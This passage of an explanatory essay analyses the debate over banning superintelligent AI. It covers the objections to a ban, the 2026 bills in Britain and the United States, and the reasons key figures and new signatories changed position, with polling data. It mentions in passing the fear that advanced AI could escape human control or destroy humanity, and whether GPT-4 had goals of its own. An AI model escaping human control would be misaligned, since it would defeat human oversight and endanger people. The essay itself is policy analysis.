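There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so it is unclear what a prohibition would forbid. The institute's press release defined it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and ControlAI defined it as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The book's sample treaty refers to AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A developer cannot measure any of these before training a system. The treaty therefore assumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the rule enforceable, but the rule also forbids much AI that is far from superintelligent.

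Two bills from 2026 show how much the scope of a ban depends on its wording. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use had the forbidden traits. The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. That definition is narrower, but the draft also makes it a crime to work on automating AI research, evidently because its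 drafters had concluded that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late.

Another objection is that the October conditions may never be met. The signatories named no body to decide when scientists agree, and no vote or poll to measure public support. Researchers might also need to experiment on very capable systems before they can agree that such systems are safe. Russell answers that developers of a technology this dangerous should have to show that it is safe, and ControlAI likewise wants AI to meet the standards of other high-risk industries. That is a good argument for a demanding test, but the test also needs to be clear, as it is in aviation, where manufacturers know which authority will certify their aircraft. *A Narrow Path* and the sample treaty would allow safety research during a ban, but nobody knows whether that research would be enough to produce a consensus about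 systems that researchers are not allowed to build.

Enforcement would require intrusive powers, as OpenAI's founders had warned. Supporters reply that inspectors could watch specialised AI chips and leave ordinary computers alone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly sympathetic to restraint, agrees that the chip supply chain gives governments leverage, but warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power. The sample treaty gives some grounds for that worry. Its agency would oversee research as well as chips, and its director could tighten the limits for 30 days before the council approved the change. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved. The agency would have these powers even though its voting rules prevent any one country from controlling it.

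Rivals might refuse to comply. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would kill the people of the country that built it along with everyone else, so no government has an interest in winning the race. As with Grace's game, this persuades only governments that believe the danger is very high. The sample treaty would add pressure by denying AI chips to countries that stayed out. Its drafters cite the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent, and admit that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway. The world has survived those four failures, but by the drafters' own reasoning it would not survive one with superintelligence. The United States, the leading AI power, was also unwilling to begin. Days after the Red Lines call, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control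 and global governance of AI".

OpenAI's founders had given the benefits of superintelligence as a reason to build it, and a prohibition would delay those benefits or give them up. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, gave the fullest answer to this objection in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which proposed closing off both AGI and superintelligence and building "Tool AI" instead. He argues that a system becomes dangerous when it is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a very capable system that is narrow and easy to control. Such tools could help cure diseases and would keep many of the benefits. How much would be lost under a prohibition therefore depends heavily on which version governments adopt. The October statement would leave today's general-purpose models alone, while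 the sample treaty would stop companies from training new ones above its limit unless the agency made an exception.

### Bills in 2026

Legislators took up the idea in 2026. In January, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September, Sobel presented a bill drafted by ControlAI, whose own published draft allows sentences of up to life imprisonment. More than 70 MPs and peers also signed a letter about superintelligence. The government would not back the bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers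 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Neither bill had become law by early December.

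## Who changed position, and what explains the change

Some of the people who called for a ban in 2025 had been asking for milder measures since 2015. Many others had not been prominent in the debate before. The table lists the positions of the best-documented people and organisations, with dates.

| | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Research (2015) | Six-month pause (March) | Prohibition until two conditions hold (October) |
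| Yoshua Bengio | Doubted that AI would become superintelligent; signed the research letter (2015) | Signed the pause letter (March) and the extinction statement (May) | Signed the Red Lines call (September) and the prohibition statement (October) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the research letter (2015) | Signed the extinction statement (May) | Signed the Red Lines call (September) and the prohibition statement (October) |
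| Stuart Russell | Co-wrote the research agenda that went with the 2015 letter | Signed the pause letter (March) | Signed the prohibition statement (October) |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky signed the research letter (2015) | Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium (March) | Yudkowsky and Soares published a book and a draft treaty for a ban (September) |
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | No known position | Licensing body (September) | Bill for compulsory evaluation of advanced AI (September) |
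| OpenAI | Altman proposed a US oversight agency, before OpenAI existed (2015) | Licensing agency (May) | Altman opposed government approval before release (May) |

### Those who moved towards a ban

The Future of Life Institute and Bengio first called for research, then a pause, then a prohibition. Yudkowsky was calling for an indefinite ban by March 2023, well before the others. Nobody in the table moved from licensing to prohibition, which counts against the explanation that people demanded a ban after failing to get licensing.

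Bengio's change is the easiest to follow because he had explained his doubts. In the January 2015 passage that Brundage quotes, he argued for a wall of complexity by noting that whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. He called this an informed guess. In October 2025, Hardin quoted him as saying that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". This change in his forecast is enough to explain his signature, even if his values stayed the same.

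Russell's position changed less than the table suggests. After signing the pause letter, he said he had asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had formed goals of its own, and was told "We have no idea". Russell wanted developers to understand such systems before building stronger ones, and in 2025 he defended the prohibition on much the same grounds.

Hawley and Blumenthal changed their position little. At the May 2023 hearing, according to Fortune (2023), Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems and disclose known risks before release. The two senators followed with the licensing framework that September. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced systems and developers could not deploy one without taking part in the evaluations. The bill would allow development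 to continue, so its sponsors have not come to support a ban.

### Altman and Bostrom

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He opened his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was mostly about beating China, that the senators were largely friendly, and that Altman did not want ill-considered rules to slow American AI down.

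According to Tech Policy Press, Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with his testimony two years earlier, when his "number one" recommendation was a licensing agency. The senator had asked a leading question about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the European Union's, according to Coconote's machine transcript, so Altman may not have meant every kind of licence. But he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation that day, and his testimony is hard to read as anything but a reversal.

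In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a new political mood. The guess is plausible, because Donald Trump had returned to the presidency promising to remove barriers to AI, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, was planning a bill to exempt developers from some rules. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Altman was calling the government's review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process". That review was voluntary, so he had not returned to his 2023 proposal.

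Bostrom, whose 2014 book did so much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since argued against waiting very long for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since without it everyone now alive will die of age, disease or something else. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The larger figure is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

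(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety researchers reduce the risk, and the best delay is then usually a few years at most, because people die during the wait. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, about one in 40 dies during each year of delay. If launching today carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it lowered that risk by at least about two percentage points. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. Under many assumptions, the best course in Bostrom's model is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

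These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In 2014 Bostrom treated reducing existential risk as the main moral priority, at least from a standpoint that includes future generations. Extinction is far worse from that standpoint, because it also prevents all later lives, and a long delay is easier to justify. He left the analysis from that standpoint for later work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes no policy recommendation, and in a note at the top of the online version, he warned that other important factors would matter in choosing the best timeline overall.

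The paper is weaker evidence of a change of mind than Altman's testimony, because Bostrom had not called for a ban in 2014. He did warn that a pause might come too early and discredit a later one, or push work into secret and military programmes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### The new signatories

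The October statement also drew signatories from outside the old debate. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim have no well-known earlier position on whether to license, pause or ban advanced AI, though they may still have held views. Bannon and Beck talk to large audiences for a living, and another signatory, Paolo Benanti, was already advising the Vatican on AI. It is safer to call these signatories newcomers to the policy debate than converts.

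Their reasons varied. Kim objected to racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters". Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, said nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers and funders knew it could not escape human control. Few people inside the leading companies signed at first. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories on launch day.

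A fairly small group that had worried about AI for years raised its demands, and a much larger and more varied group joined it at the end of the period. These two changes may need different explanations.

### Progress, failed rules and the labs' ambitions

Five explanations are worth testing. Each implies something about who should have moved and when.

| Explanation | Who should have moved | When |
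|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | People who follow the technology closely | Soon after major advances |
| Failure of binding rules | Former supporters of regulation | After September 2024 |
| Labs naming superintelligence as their goal | People who distrust the companies | After the labs announced the goal |
| Public opinion | Politicians and others who depend on public support | After opposition rose |
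| Campaigning with short statements | People with little else in common | When campaigners published a text |

Faster AI progress fits the 2023 changes well, since the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay both came within weeks of GPT-4. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together came close to the "AGI Sputnik" that Goertzel and Pitt had predicted. Bengio also revised his forecast, as one would expect if progress changed minds. Progress explains less about 2025, because capabilities had been rising steadily and no single advance came just before the October statement. Progress also doesn't explain why people chose a ban, since Altman watched the same progress from closer than almost anyone and moved away from regulation.

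There had been two setbacks for binding rules on AI in the meantime. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In January 2025 Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers of the most powerful systems report their safety tests to the government. Both came before Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the two statements of 2025, so they could have contributed to the change in position.

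The idea that these setbacks led people to call for a ban does not fit the people involved, however. Yudkowsky already wanted a ban 18 months before the veto, and Hawley and Blumenthal, who had supported licensing, responded to the setbacks with another regulatory bill. None of the signatories whom Hardin quotes mentioned the veto or the repeal. Regulation had not failed completely, either. Shortly before the October statement, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which according to the Future of Life Institute makes companies disclose their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. The setbacks may have convinced some campaigners that they had little to lose by asking for more, but the evidence for that is thin.

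Several signatories mentioned the companies' ambitions. Aguirre objected to corporations "racing toward smarter-than-human AI". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said people want AI tools for particular problems, and that this is not what technology companies mean by building superintelligence. The institute chose which quotations to publish, so they are not a fair sample of signatories' reasons. Still, the quotations suggest why the 2025 statement referred to superintelligence, while the 2023 letter had referred to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

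The timing fits only loosely, since Altman was writing about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015 and OpenAI's founders discussed how to govern superintelligence in 2023. By 2025, though, companies were advertising the goal more openly. Meta, for instance, named its new AI division Superintelligence Labs that summer. Campaigners no longer had to persuade newcomers that anyone was trying to build superintelligence.

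### What the polls show

The Future of Life Institute published a poll three days before the October statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64 per cent were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, 16 per cent were "ambiguous" and 16 per cent were "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 per cent into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

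In its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute wrote that only 5 per cent supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that. The 5 per cent are the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible", the most extreme answer on offer. Subtracting them from 100 counts everyone else as an opponent of a race, including:

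- about 11 per cent who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes
- the 16 per cent with ambiguous views
- about 4 per cent who fit none of the three groups, presumably because they were unsure

Some of the 11 per cent may not mind a race, since companies can race each other through normal business processes. Another question in the same survey suggests that 5 per cent is too low even as a measure of support for the status quo. Among the adults who knew least about current AI, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. This group made up 15 per cent of the sample, so those supporters alone come to about 6 per cent of all adults. The defensible figure for opposition is 64 per cent, and just over half of those opponents would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions.

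The wording may also have raised the figure. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI, and that it had enormous potential benefits and extreme risks.

A 2023 poll had already found a majority for preventing superintelligence. That September, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution. The institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 67 per cent wanted to restrict the power of AI models. Vox reported that 63 per cent in the same poll thought regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The 2025 figure was almost identical, at 64 per cent, but it combines people who would never allow superhuman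 AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, while the 2023 question was about the aim of regulation. The two results give no sign of a surge in opposition, but because the questions differ, they cannot show whether it grew or shrank by a few points.

Other polls from 2023 also show that caution was already popular. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the group updated until early 2024, includes several on a pause. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69 per cent of people supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading an argument for it. About a week later, without the argument, 58 per cent did. Support was 56 per cent in June and 58 per cent in August. A flat ban was much less popular; in March, only 24 per cent thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 48 per cent thought it was a bad one. In June 2024, *Time* reported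 that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over being first to develop it.

Since these majorities already existed in 2023, opinion alone cannot explain why prominent people called for a prohibition in 2025. Public attention to AI might have changed more. In April 2023, 51 per cent of Americans backed a pause on AI research, but only 8 per cent said they worried about AI a lot or nearly all the time. The AI Policy Institute conceded that year that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. Rising attention could have made politicians and celebrities more willing to sign, but these polls do not measure public attention up to October 2025.

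Public support also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82 per cent of likely voters agreed that companies should have to demonstrate control over smarter-than-human AI before building it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, so that figure is probably somewhat high. When the same voters had to choose between compulsory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, they chose standards by 66 to 21 per cent. The October statement's conditional wording is much closer to the first question than to the second.

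### Why people sign

Campaigning almost certainly explains the date of the October statement, because getting hundreds of people to sign the same text takes organizing. It also explains how Bannon and Rice both came to sign. The statement is only 30 words long, so there was little in it for either of them to reject. The institute promoted the cause in other ways too, such as a contest with more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on *Keep the Future Human*.

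The best evidence on how signatories think comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper on the pause letter written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read the whole letter.

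They signed because they wanted AI companies, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give cautious companies some cover. Many were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power than about extinction, but the programmer James Koppel held a view close to prohibition. He thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1 per cent chance that it would wipe out humanity. Vardi also signed, although he was nowhere near supporting prohibition.

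Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that about three quarters of the people they contacted did not take part, and that they heard nothing from experts who had refused to sign. They interviewed people only once, in the weeks after the letter had attracted fierce criticism, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from parts of it. Their interviews cannot show whether anyone's views changed over time, or why people signed a different statement in 2025. But they give reason to expect that many of the October signatories also agreed more with the general direction of the text than with its exact terms.

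Campaigning, helped by the labs' open talk of superintelligence, therefore accounts well for the newcomers, but it does not explain why the campaigners wanted a prohibition in the first place. The Future of Life Institute could already gather thousands of signatures in 2015, and it used them to ask for research. It and Bengio most likely asked for more later because progress sped up. A research programme that seemed early enough when superintelligence looked decades away could seem far too late when it looked a few years away.
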